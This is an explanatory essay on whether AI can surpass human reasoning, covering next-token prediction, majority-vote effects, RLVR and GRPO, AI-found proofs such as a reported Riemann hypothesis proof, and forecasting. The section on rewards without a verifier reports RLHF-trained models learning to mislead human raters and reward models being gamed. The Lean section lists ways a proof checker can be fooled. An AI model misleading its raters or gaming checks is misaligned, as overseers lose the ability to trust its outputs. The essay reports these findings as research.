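Yudkowsky also wrote that predicting internet text is a harder task than being a human. Critics answered that the comparison makes little sense, because people also predict what they will see and hear, and doing that perfectly would be just as hard. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he only meant to refute the idea that imitation can't make a model smarter than the people who wrote the text. The argument supports this narrower point, since better predictions keep lowering the loss past the human level. But it doesn't show how far a real network, with limited size and training text, will get. For example, seeing factored numbers on web pages isn't enough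 for a model to learn to factor huge numbers.

### People against models at guessing the next word

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, tested whether early language models had passed people at predicting the next token, the task they are pretrained on. Sixty people read random passages from the web and made 18,530 guesses at the next token. They were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56%. Even a model with 125 million weights beat every participant. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%.

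Unfamiliar tokens explain part of the gap, which shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole words. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have won because they had broader general knowledge, and that a good predictor can still be bad at planning. The smallest models in the experiment predicted text better than people do, but they wrote less coherently and were poor at nearly everything else. The result shows that models can exceed human ability at prediction, but it's weak evidence about reasoning.

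A model may give human answers even when it can predict the world better than people can. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, imagines a model that has learned a pattern in astronomical records that no astronomer has noticed. If a user asks where Venus will be on 16 June, the model will probably answer as an astronomer would, because people usually write the answers to such questions. If the user types the start of an observation, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", the most likely continuation is the true position. Cunningham knew of no clear case of this in a real model.

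### What a majority vote removes

Imitation can also produce better answers in a simpler way, by removing errors that differ from person to person. Suppose that 101 people answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with probability 60%, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are:

P(majority right) = Σ C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 51 to 101, ≈ 98%

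C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k people are right. With only three people, the majority is right 65% of the time.

A language model can produce the result of such a vote without anyone counting answers. If 60% of authors in its training text give the correct answer, a well-trained model gives that answer a probability of about 60%. Software that picks answers at random in these proportions will be right about 60% of the time, no better than a typical author. If it always picks the most probable answer, it will give the majority's answer, which is correct in this case.

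Developers control this choice with a setting called the temperature, T. The software usually raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 the chance of picking the correct answer in this example rises from 60% to 69%, and at T = 0.1 it rises to 98%.

The vote only works if people make different mistakes. Suppose a common misconception leads everyone to the wrong answer on a quarter of all questions, and on the rest each person is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. Each person is still right 60% of the time overall, but the majority is now right only 75% of the time, and adding more people would not raise that figure.

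When most people make the same mistake, a majority vote is less accurate than a single person. If each of 101 people is right 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Most people get the Linda problem wrong, so a model that follows the majority would make the mistake more often than people do. This is one reason common human biases can persist no matter how much text a model is trained on. The models' better answers about base rates must have some other source, such as textbooks that explain the mistake.

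### A chess model that beat its teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of voting in chess, where ratings measure skill well. They took about a billion human games from the website Lichess and trained small transformers to continue the written record of a game. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. They did not give the models the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

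At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, although Zhang and colleagues also give a figure of about 1450 for the 1000 model. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 500 points higher than an opponent should score about 95% against them. At a temperature of 1, where the model plays moves in the proportions it has learned, the advantage disappeared.

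Zhang and colleagues also prove that if every player contributes equally in every position, a perfect imitator's expected score can't exceed the best player's, because it is the average of all the players' scores.

Lowering the temperature helped mainly in a few critical positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder, and different players blunder in different ways. According to a strong chess program, the model trained on the weakest players chose the best move 23% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 30% of the time at 0.001. Its estimated chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points in an average position, but by more than five in some.

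The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training games were too similar, and they found that players in this group varied less in the moves they chose from common positions. In their explanation, a player rated 1000 is roughly a 1500 player who makes random errors, but the gap between 1500 and 2000 involves more than random errors. A vote can recover a missing skill only if that skill appears somewhere in the data.

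This is good evidence that an imitator can beat every one of its sources. Most positions after about the fifteenth move occur only once in the data, so the model had to treat similar positions alike and could not just count the moves played in each one. But a rating of 1500 is far below a master's, and Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence of new abstract reasoning or of solutions beyond a human expert.

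### Choosing the right author and combining several

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three ways in which a model can surpass its sources:

- Denoising removes independent errors, as in chess.
- Selection follows whichever source is competent on the question.
- Generalisation combines facts from several sources to answer a question that none of them could.

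They tested all three on a large set of invented facts, which no model could have already learned. Simulated experts knew different parts of the set and wrote short texts about it. In the denoising test, each expert knew only 20% of the facts, yet a model trained on texts from 100 experts answered over 80% of questions correctly. Most experts were wrong about any given fact, but their wrong answers varied, so the true answer was still the most common one and the model learned it.

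Selection can work even when many people share a misconception, as long as people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 50% of medical ones correctly, and a doctor does the reverse. Over an equal mix of questions, each is right 70% of the time. If each of them writes 80% of the text in their own field, a model that imitates the text is right

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%

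of the time, even without a low temperature. If they write equally about both fields, the figure falls back to 70%. If they write mostly about each other's field, it falls to 58%.

Abreu and colleagues found the same pattern. With enough experts who kept closely to their own subjects, a model came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. Real writers often keep to subjects they know, but not always. Cunningham notes that the people who write most about conspiracy theories tend to be the least accurate, so a model that follows the typical text about these theories will do worse than an average person.

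Generalisation is harder. In a simple example, Ana knows that a coffee, a sandwich and a cake cost £12 together, and that the sandwich costs £5. Ben knows the same total and that the cake costs £4. Neither can work out the price of the coffee, but someone who reads both sets of notes can see that it is £3.

Abreu and colleagues asked a model questions like "Who is the mayor of the town where this composer was born?", where one expert knew the birthplace and another knew the mayor. The model answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which names often occur together. When it could first write down the intermediate fact, accuracy rose above 60%. The model had only a billion weights, but early trials suggested that a larger one would gain little without written steps.

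Cunningham adds that people recognise good work more easily than they produce it, so a model can learn from their judgements to write what they could not have written themselves. In one study Cunningham cites, people preferred summaries by a model trained on human ratings to summaries by human writers 70% of the time. The comparison may be unfair, because the writers may not have been trying to meet the raters' criteria.

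### Better text instead of more compute

If a model's reasoning depends on who wrote its training text and what they wrote about, developers can improve that reasoning by changing the text. Changing the text is separate from adding compute, and in Patel and Han's small experiments it helped more than better models and training methods did.

The simplest way is to choose the model's training text. Developers can remove careless pages and repeat careful ones, which works like having the lawyer write more of the legal texts. But some choices can do harm. Fine-tuning on answers by paid non-experts raises most benchmark scores, but Cunningham suspects it may leave a model less able to use what specialists wrote.

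Developers can also rewrite text. When Abreu and colleagues added varied rewordings of the individual facts, accuracy on the combined questions rose from 34% to 37%, even though the rewordings added no new information. Rewording the combined examples made no difference.

Synthetic text can help more if something separates good examples from bad ones. A model gains nothing on average by imitating its own unfiltered answers, because they already follow the probabilities it has learned. Suppose it solves 60% of a set of problems, and a checker accepts 95% of its correct solutions and 10% of its wrong ones. Of every 100 solutions, the checker keeps 57 correct and 4 wrong, so 93% of the training examples are correct.

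According to Epoch AI, when a reasoning model reaches a correct answer, developers use its chain of thought as a worked example for other models. Grok 3 did well on AIME problems even without long reasoning, which suggests that xAI may have done this. Filtering by the final answer also keeps solutions that are right for the wrong reason, like the chain of thought that led a model to choose the coffee bean.

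A robotics experiment shows how much the quality of examples can matter when their number stays the same. In *OneDemo* (2026), a system learned nine tasks by practising from a single demonstration of each, then produced demonstrations for another model to imitate. The imitators succeeded 99.6% of the time on average, against 76.3% for imitators trained on the same number of demonstrations from an earlier system. On every task, the imitator did at least as well as the system that produced its examples, probably because it learned only from successful attempts. However, handling objects is very different from judging an argument, and the better examples here came from a system that learned by trial and reward, not from a person.

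### Methods that nobody has written down

Voting, selection and combination all work only if the data already contains the parts of a good answer. Abreu and colleagues say their scheme does not cover "skill discovery", in which a model acquires an ability that none of its sources has even in part.

*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* presents the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson's distinction between three ways for AI to solve an open problem: working through a very long proof, connecting ideas from different fields, and building a new body of theory. A model disproved Erdős's distance conjecture in the second way, by applying an idea from another branch of mathematics. Human text could in principle supply both parts of such a solution, even if nobody had put them together.

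Constructing a new theory is different, because pretraining favours a method only if it helps to predict existing text. It would favour Kepler's laws, for example, because they make Brahe's tables easier to predict. But if nobody has used an idea and nothing on record depends on it, learning it would not improve any predictions. To find such an idea, a system has to try steps that nobody has written down and check which ones work.

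## Training on answers that can be checked

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) could in principle teach a model methods that appear nowhere in its training text, because the verifier rewards any method that leads to a correct answer, even one nobody knew in advance. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. In many experiments on small models, RLVR mainly made a model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve. Yet the strongest systems, which developers also train with verifiers, have solved problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

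### One round of training

The most common version of RLVR is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, set out how it works. For each problem there are four steps:

1. The model writes a group of separate solutions. They differ because the software picks each token partly at random.
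2. A verifier compares each final answer with the known correct one and gives a reward R, usually 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
3. A formula turns the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each solution did than its group.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the weights so that tokens in solutions with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens in the others less likely.

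The advantage of solution i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

Suppose a weak model tries the exercise about packs of pens eight times and gets it right once. The average reward is 1/8 = 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.331. So the advantages are

- for the correct solution, (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ 2.65
- for each wrong solution, (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ −0.38

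The single success therefore counts seven times as much as each failure. If four of the eight solutions were correct, each success would get an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. If seven were correct, each success would get +0.38 and the one failure −2.65, so the model learns most from whichever outcome is rarer.

GRPO limits each update to keep one lucky attempt from changing the model too much. Chen and colleagues' version gives no further benefit for making a token more than 28% more likely than before, or more than 20% less likely.

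Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, even those in bad steps of a solution that reached the correct answer. The method still works because useful steps appear more often in correct solutions than in incorrect ones, so over thousands of problems the model becomes more likely to produce them.

### When every attempt fails

If all eight solutions are wrong, every reward is 0 and so is the average. Each advantage is then also 0, so the problem has no effect on the weights. This means the model gets no help with exactly the problems it can't yet solve. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call such a set of solutions a zero-advantage group. The advantages are also 0 when all eight solutions are right, but then the model has little left to learn from the problem.

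If the model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, all G attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G. At a success rate of 1%, every attempt fails in 92% of groups of eight and 72% of groups of 32. At 0.01%, every attempt fails in 99.7% of groups of 32.

When a program learns a game such as Go by playing against itself, one side wins every game, so there is always a success to learn from, and the opponent improves at the same rate as the player. The difficulty of a mathematics problem doesn't adjust to the model's ability, so developers have to find problems at the right level or give the model some help.

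Chen and colleagues trained one copy of a model to split problems into smaller questions, and rewarded it when at least one attempt that used those questions reached the right answer. A second copy then practised on the original problems. When it did badly on one, they gave it the smaller questions as hints and trained it to write the resulting correct solutions without them. Even before any training, such hints had raised the share of problems that a model could solve in several attempts, so the model evidently had the knowledge it needed but had trouble combining it.

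### What pass@k measures

To find out whether RLVR adds new abilities, researchers compare models by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. For a single problem with success rate p, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. So pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, and pass@256 roughly measures what it can solve at all.

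Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. For example, suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@256 is almost 100%. After training, it always solves 60 of the problems and never solves the other 40, so both scores are 60%. The trained model is much more useful to someone who needs a good answer on the first attempt, but it can no longer solve 40 problems that the base model could solve with enough attempts.

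Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k when answers are short. Answers in AIME, the American school competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. A model with a pass@256 of 20% on AIME may be unable to solve any of the problems properly.

### Whether RLVR widens what a model can solve

Yang Yue and colleagues made this comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). RLVR often improved pass@1, but when given many attempts, the base models did about as well as the trained ones, and sometimes better. They concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to produce solutions the base model could already find, but doesn't widen the range of problems it can solve.

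Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, looked for the same effect in the weights. They trained two models on a game in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. Every ten training steps, they split the change in the weights into simple components and kept only the largest. The models then earned much lower rewards in training but did nearly as well on new problems. Ye and colleagues take this as support for the view that RLVR mostly changes how a model chooses among solutions it already has. The result is weak evidence for that view, because a mathematically simple change in the weights can have complicated effects.

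Cai and colleagues report that other studies reached more favourable conclusions. One found that longer, carefully controlled training does expand the range of problems a model can solve. Others found real gains in reasoning when they judged the model's reasoning steps as well as its final answer.

Cai and colleagues' own curriculum had three rounds. In each round, they let the model try each training problem up to 256 times to identify problems at or just past the limit of its ability. They then fine-tuned the model on a teacher model's solutions to 20 of those problems and trained it with ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Averaged across five models and three sets of competition problems, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, compared with a fall of 0.5 points under ordinary RLVR.

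The results behind that second average vary widely. The table shows pass@256 for three of the fifteen comparisons. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, most of them easier than AIME problems.

| Model and test | Base model | Ordinary RLVR | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 26.7% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH500 | 73.6% | 55.4% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 12.2% | 36.7% | 33.3% |

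Ordinary RLVR lowered the score by up to 18 points for Llama but raised it by up to 24 for Qwen3-8B, where it did slightly better than the curriculum. So RLVR doesn't always leave a model's range unchanged or narrow it. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, and half of the base models' AIME scores were no higher than random guessing might produce.

The results are similar when counted by individual problem. After the curriculum, the models could solve 226 of the 538 problems that the base models had left unsolved, but they could no longer solve 38 that the base models had solved. The teacher's solutions may explain much of the gain, although there were only about 60 per model. If so, the models learned new methods from those solutions, and RLVR then made the methods reliable.

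These five models and the two that Ye and colleagues trained on the number game each have seven or eight billion weights. Leading models are far larger and get much more reinforcement learning, so results on small models are a poor guide to them.

A base model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any proof. If a proof has 40 difficult steps and the model has a 10% chance of getting each one right, it would write the whole proof about once in 10⁴⁰ attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises the chance per step to 90%, about 1.5% of attempts succeed, and 256 attempts give a 98% chance of at least one proof. The base model could already do each step, but in practice it would never have written the whole proof. Making known steps more reliable can therefore produce new results, and mathematics is the best place to look for them.

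### From competitions to research problems

In 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest mathematics competition for school students. They solved five of the six problems, far more than an untrained adult could. But olympiad problems have known solutions that a talented teenager can find within hours.

FrontierMath is a harder test that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. Its main part consists of unpublished problems, many at research level, with answers that a program can check. The writer Benjamin Todd had expected models to reach 32% by the end of 2026, but he reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that they had reached 94% by September. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the questions, so high scores by its own models are somewhat less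 informative.

A project called First Proof avoids that weakness. Mathematicians contribute research problems that they have solved but never posted online, and experts referee the AI systems' proofs. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes the second batch, which tested four systems built on models that were public in late May 2026. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a proof that needed at most minor revisions. Computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Ten problems is a small sample, and a problem counted as solved if any one of the four systems produced a good proof, but nobody could select only the successes afterwards.

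### What a proof checker does

Human referees may need months to check a long proof. A proof checker does it automatically if someone has written the proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which every step is explicit. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small piece of code, the kernel, tests whether each step follows from basic axioms. The kernel could have a bug, so programmers have written separate versions in several programming languages, which are unlikely to all have the same bug.

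Training with a proof checker is stricter than training with a verifier that only compares final answers. The model is rewarded only if every step of its proof is valid, so a lucky guess earns no reward.

A checker also makes long proofs much easier to find. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) describes how mathematicians can break a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and combine them knowing that each one is correct. Suppose a proof consists of 1,000 intermediate results, and a model proves each one correctly half the time. If the proof is checked only at the end, the model will succeed about once in 10³⁰¹ attempts. Checking each result before moving on lets it finish with an average of two attempts per result, or about 2,000 in all. Someone still has to choose the right 1,000 results, and for a famous open problem that is usually the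 hardest part.

noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists three things that the kernel doesn't guarantee. A file can add its own axioms, and so assume what it should prove. It can contain a placeholder that marks a step as finished when it isn't. Software can search for both. The third is harder to detect, because the formal statement may differ from the problem that mathematicians care about. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone forgets to write "greater than 2", a model can disprove the statement in one line, since 2 is not the sum of two primes. The checker would accept that disproof, and it would be worthless.

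### Hundreds of problems at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts contain solutions to, or progress on, 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI lists 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems the model tried. They include 90 of the top 500 problems in an AI-generated ranking covering all of mathematics.

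Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from a single fixed procedure. The average result took as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive public service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. A proof checker catches this kind of error, but many of the results have no complete Lean proof. Leech and colleagues put the share with one at 42%, while Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) puts it at 34% (127 of the 372).

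### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous result came six weeks later. In 1859 the mathematician Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which is closely connected to how the prime numbers are distributed. He hypothesized that all the points where this function equals zero lie on one line in the complex plane, apart from some that are easy to find. If he was right, simple formulas for the number of primes below a given size are about as accurate as they could be.

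In August 2026 a research version of Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed, but raised the share of zeros known to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's October release included a proof that a large region away from the line contains no zeros. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a full proof, which he had found with Claude in about six weeks.

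The proof is a collection of Lean files totalling about 17 million lines. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof within a day. They ran several independent checkers, two of which have been proven unable to accept a false argument, and ruled out the other ways to fool a checker. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) notes that the proof adds no unproven assumptions and that its formal statement matches the original hypothesis.

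*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a note by Alpöge on who did what. He says he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and that he found the right setting for the real problem. From then on, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

His main example concerns an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, which settles a version of the hypothesis for polynomials instead of whole numbers. The argument relies on multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial has the same root. Differentiating a polynomial can reveal a repeated root, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. Ideas from the simplified setting led Alpöge and Claude to try replacing multiplicity with a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude proposed a chain of √X links for a sum of length X. Alpöge expected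 this one line to astonish other mathematicians.

### New reasoning or very wide search

An AI system could get results like these by trying a huge number of things and keeping what works. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best ones, is a fairly clear example. Mathematicians tried it on 67 problems in 2025. It slightly improved the best known result on 23 and matched it on 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, thought an expert could have found any one of these results in a few months.

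Tao held a similar view of language models in March 2026. By then, AI had helped solve about 50 of the roughly 1,100 problems Erdős left. Tao told Patel that these results looked impressive because people only heard about the successes, and that in systematic tests an AI tool solved any given problem 1% or 2% of the time. Nearly all of the 50 were problems that hardly anyone had worked on. He compared the tools to machines in a dark mountain range that can jump two metres, so they reach the top of every low wall but can't climb a cliff in stages. He thought AI was better than human experts at breadth but worse at depth.

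The success rate has since risen to about 9% of OpenAI's 4,000 problems, counting partial progress. OpenAI hasn't published which problems the model failed on, so outsiders can't tell whether the solved ones were unusually easy. But a low success rate is weak evidence about how the model solves the problems it does solve. A mathematician who fully solved 234 of 4,000 open problems would be the most successful in history, and nobody would attribute those solutions to luck.

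The amount of searching within a single problem matters more. If a proof has 50 steps with ten plausible options at each, there are 10⁵⁰ ways to proceed. The model had at most about 20 million tokens per result, so it could have tried only a tiny fraction of them. It must have been good at judging which steps were promising, which is a large part of what people mean by mathematical reasoning. Only 21% of the 372 results are counterexamples, the easiest type to find by trying many cases. The rest are mostly general proofs.

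Human mathematicians search too. Tao told Patel that they usually start a new problem by trying the standard methods one at a time. In the best papers, these methods solve about 80% of the problem, and someone has to invent a technique for the rest. He hadn't yet seen AI invent one. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Tao had also said that mathematicians valued the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof would probably need new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

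By that standard, which Tao set eight months earlier, the proof is strong evidence of new reasoning. It is less clear how much of that reasoning was Claude's. Alpöge, an expert, chose the approach, and as an Anthropic employee he has a reason to praise the company's model. The proof was also much longer than it needed to be. One team has already cut it from 17 million lines to about 76,000, according to *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026). The extra length suggests a good deal of trial and error, though it could also come from careless writing. Even so, Claude's proposal of √X links looks like a real idea, and wide search alone doesn't explain why a model would come up with it.

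Some evidence suggests that models also prove familiar theorems in their own way. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares AI proofs with those in Euclid's *Elements*, the ancient Greek geometry textbook, by the earlier results each proof uses. The AI proofs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to Euclid's, and the gap was more likely to appear on propositions with complex proofs. So the models were not just reciting Euclid, although they may have picked up their style from more recent textbooks. The difference also doesn't show that the AI proofs are better.

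The mathematician Kit Yates goes further in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He thinks AI has now overtaken people in what may be the hardest kind of thinking, and he compares the proof to move 37 in AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake and later admired. The comparison is apt because AlphaGo also improved by practising with a reliable verifier, the rules of Go. But Claude had help from Alpöge, whereas AlphaGo played that match without help.

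Proving theorems is also only one part of mathematics. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) uses Turing's 1936 paper on computability as an example. Turing had to notice that a clerk following a rulebook could be a mathematical object before he had anything to prove. RLVR doesn't train this ability directly, because a verifier can check whether an answer is correct but not whether the question was worth asking. People posed all of the famous problems that AI solved in 2026.

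A valid proof also doesn't have to explain why its theorem is true. Alpöge doesn't yet understand every argument in his own proof, and *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true." Tao warned of this in his essay three months before the proof, arguing that the goal of mathematics is to produce results that people can understand and build on, and that AI makes proofs faster than mathematicians can absorb them. This is a good reason not to equate solved problems with progress in mathematics, but it doesn't show that the reasoning was poor.

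The dispute over search hardly matters to a comparison with a typical human. An untrained adult with a proof checker, unlimited paper and a year to work would not solve any of these problems. At least in mathematics, the gap is one of quality. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the same models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Lean can't check a seating plan, and the couple learn whether it was a good one only at the wedding itself.

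## Questions whose answers cannot be checked at once

People often wait much longer than the wedding couple to learn whether they chose well, and sometimes they never find out. Someone who fixes a mortgage rate for ten years won't know until the end whether it was the cheaper choice. A city that builds a tram line can measure traffic afterwards, but it can't observe what traffic would have been without the tram. Two sensible friends may disagree about whether leaving a secure job was a good decision, even when they know everything that followed.

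RLVR needs an automatic check of every attempt, so it doesn't work directly on such questions. *SARL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives strategic planning and philosophy as examples of subjects without a reliable reward. Even definite answers can be hard to check. *CAPE* (Ball, 2025) cites a finding that only 60% of a set of mathematics problems had a single numerical answer that a simple rule could verify. For complex questions from several subjects, the share was 45%.

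### Rewards without a verifier

The most common substitute for an immediate check is a human rater, but a rating measures what convinces the rater. Suppose raters accept 30% of plainly worded wrong answers and 60% of wrong answers that sound confident and cite details. A model that can't find the right answer can then double its average reward by changing its style. Raters also disagree, and Ball cites disagreement of 30% to 50% on subtle comparisons.

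Jiaxin Wen and colleagues measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). After training on human feedback, their models were no better at the tasks, but people who had a few minutes to check the answers accepted more of the wrong ones. The increase was 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 on programming problems. Those models are now old, but rating gets harder as models write about things that raters understand less well.

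Because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. This model can reproduce the raters' mistakes and add its own. Ball describes research by Leo Gao and colleagues in which the predicted rating kept rising during training while the real quality of the answers fell. The training algorithm can also favour long wrong answers over short ones. If it spreads the penalty for a wrong answer evenly over the tokens, each token of a 1,000-token answer gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 100-token answer. A reader may mistake the extra length for thoroughness.

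Written criteria make judgements more consistent. Ball had five people judge 500 model outputs. They agreed 63% of the time on questions as vague as "Is this good medical advice?" and 85% of the time on whether an answer recommended only drugs from an approved list and flagged reasons not to take them. When they ran a program that applied the rule, they agreed 99% of the time. Ball, whose company develops this method, concludes that most requirements become objective once the context is fixed. But agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since an answer can recommend an approved drug and mention every risk but treat the wrong disease.

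Wang and colleagues tried a reward that ignores the answer completely. Their software sorts the steps in a chain of thought into groups of similar steps, such as calculating or checking, and links two groups when a step from one directly follows a step from the other. The reward is

R = C / 2 + 1 / (1 + L)

C runs from 0 to 1 and measures how often groups linked to the same group are also linked to each other. L is the average number of links on the shortest path between two groups. The reward is therefore highest for a tightly connected chain of thought.

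They trained a model with 4 billion weights on old AIME problems in this way. Its average score on four mathematics tests rose from 64.5% to 72.2%, slightly above the 71.7% it reached when trained with the correct answers. So much of the usual gain on these tests may come from better organised reasoning. The same reward raised scores on open-ended tasks by a relative 30% to 35%, but the benchmark for those tasks uses language models as judges, and these may also give higher scores to answers that merely look well organised. The reward also doesn't depend on whether an argument's conclusion is true.

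Forecasting is a good test of reasoning when answers cannot be checked at once, because a forecast can persuade everyone who reads it and still turn out wrong.

### The Brier score

Forecasts are usually scored with the same penalty as calibration, (p − a)², except that a is now 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average over many forecasts is the Brier score, and lower is better. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance to a rail strike, 70% to a change of mayor and 20% to a drought, and only the strike happens. The score is

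((0.9 − 1)² + (0.7 − 0)² + (0.2 − 0)²) / 3 = (0.01 + 0.49 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.18

Perfect foresight would score 0, and always saying 50% would score 0.25.

If the true chance of an event is q, the expected penalty for saying p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term comes from the uncertainty of the event, so no forecaster can reduce it. The first term is zero only when p = q, so honest probabilities do best over many questions.

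Scoring forecasters on a single question can still reward overconfidence. If an event has a 60% chance of happening, someone who says 95% will score better than someone who says 60% whenever it happens, even though the 95% forecast has the higher expected squared error (0.36, compared with 0.24). A developer who trained or chose a model on a handful of outcomes might therefore end up with an overconfident one.

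Developers can sometimes test their systems on past events instead of waiting for new outcomes. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes how startups give their systems a snapshot of old data, ask about events that have since happened, and repeat the exercise with different instructions. A person couldn't repeat the exercise this way because they would remember the result. The method fails if the outcome has leaked into the model's training text or the snapshot.

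### Forecasts by the public and by models

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, prevents leakage by asking only about the future. Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*). Software uses databases to generate half of the questions, such as whether a swimmer will still hold a world record next month. The other half come from prediction platforms, where people bet or vote on questions such as whether anyone will walk on Mars by 2030.

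In 2024 the median forecast from the public came second on the leaderboard, behind the superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. By October 2025 it had dropped to 22nd, below many language models. The superforecasters still led with a Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model at the time (lower is better). The gap of 0.02 is about how much a forecaster's score would worsen from being 14 percentage points away from the true probability on every question.

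Models have also done better than amateurs in other contests. In a 2025 contest with 2,975 entrants, most of them human, the best bot came ninth, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* (2026). During the 2026 football World Cup, researchers at Trinity College Dublin asked fans and AI systems for the chances of a win, a loss and a draw. The Scientist's *AI and Humans Duel to Predict World Cup Outcomes* (2026) reported partway through the tournament that the AI systems averaged 158 points below the betting odds and the fans 725 below. The gap was smaller for fans who had predicted more than half of the matches. All of these people chose to take part, so they were probably more interested in the questions than a typical adult, and may well have been better at answering them.

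### Parity with the best forecasters

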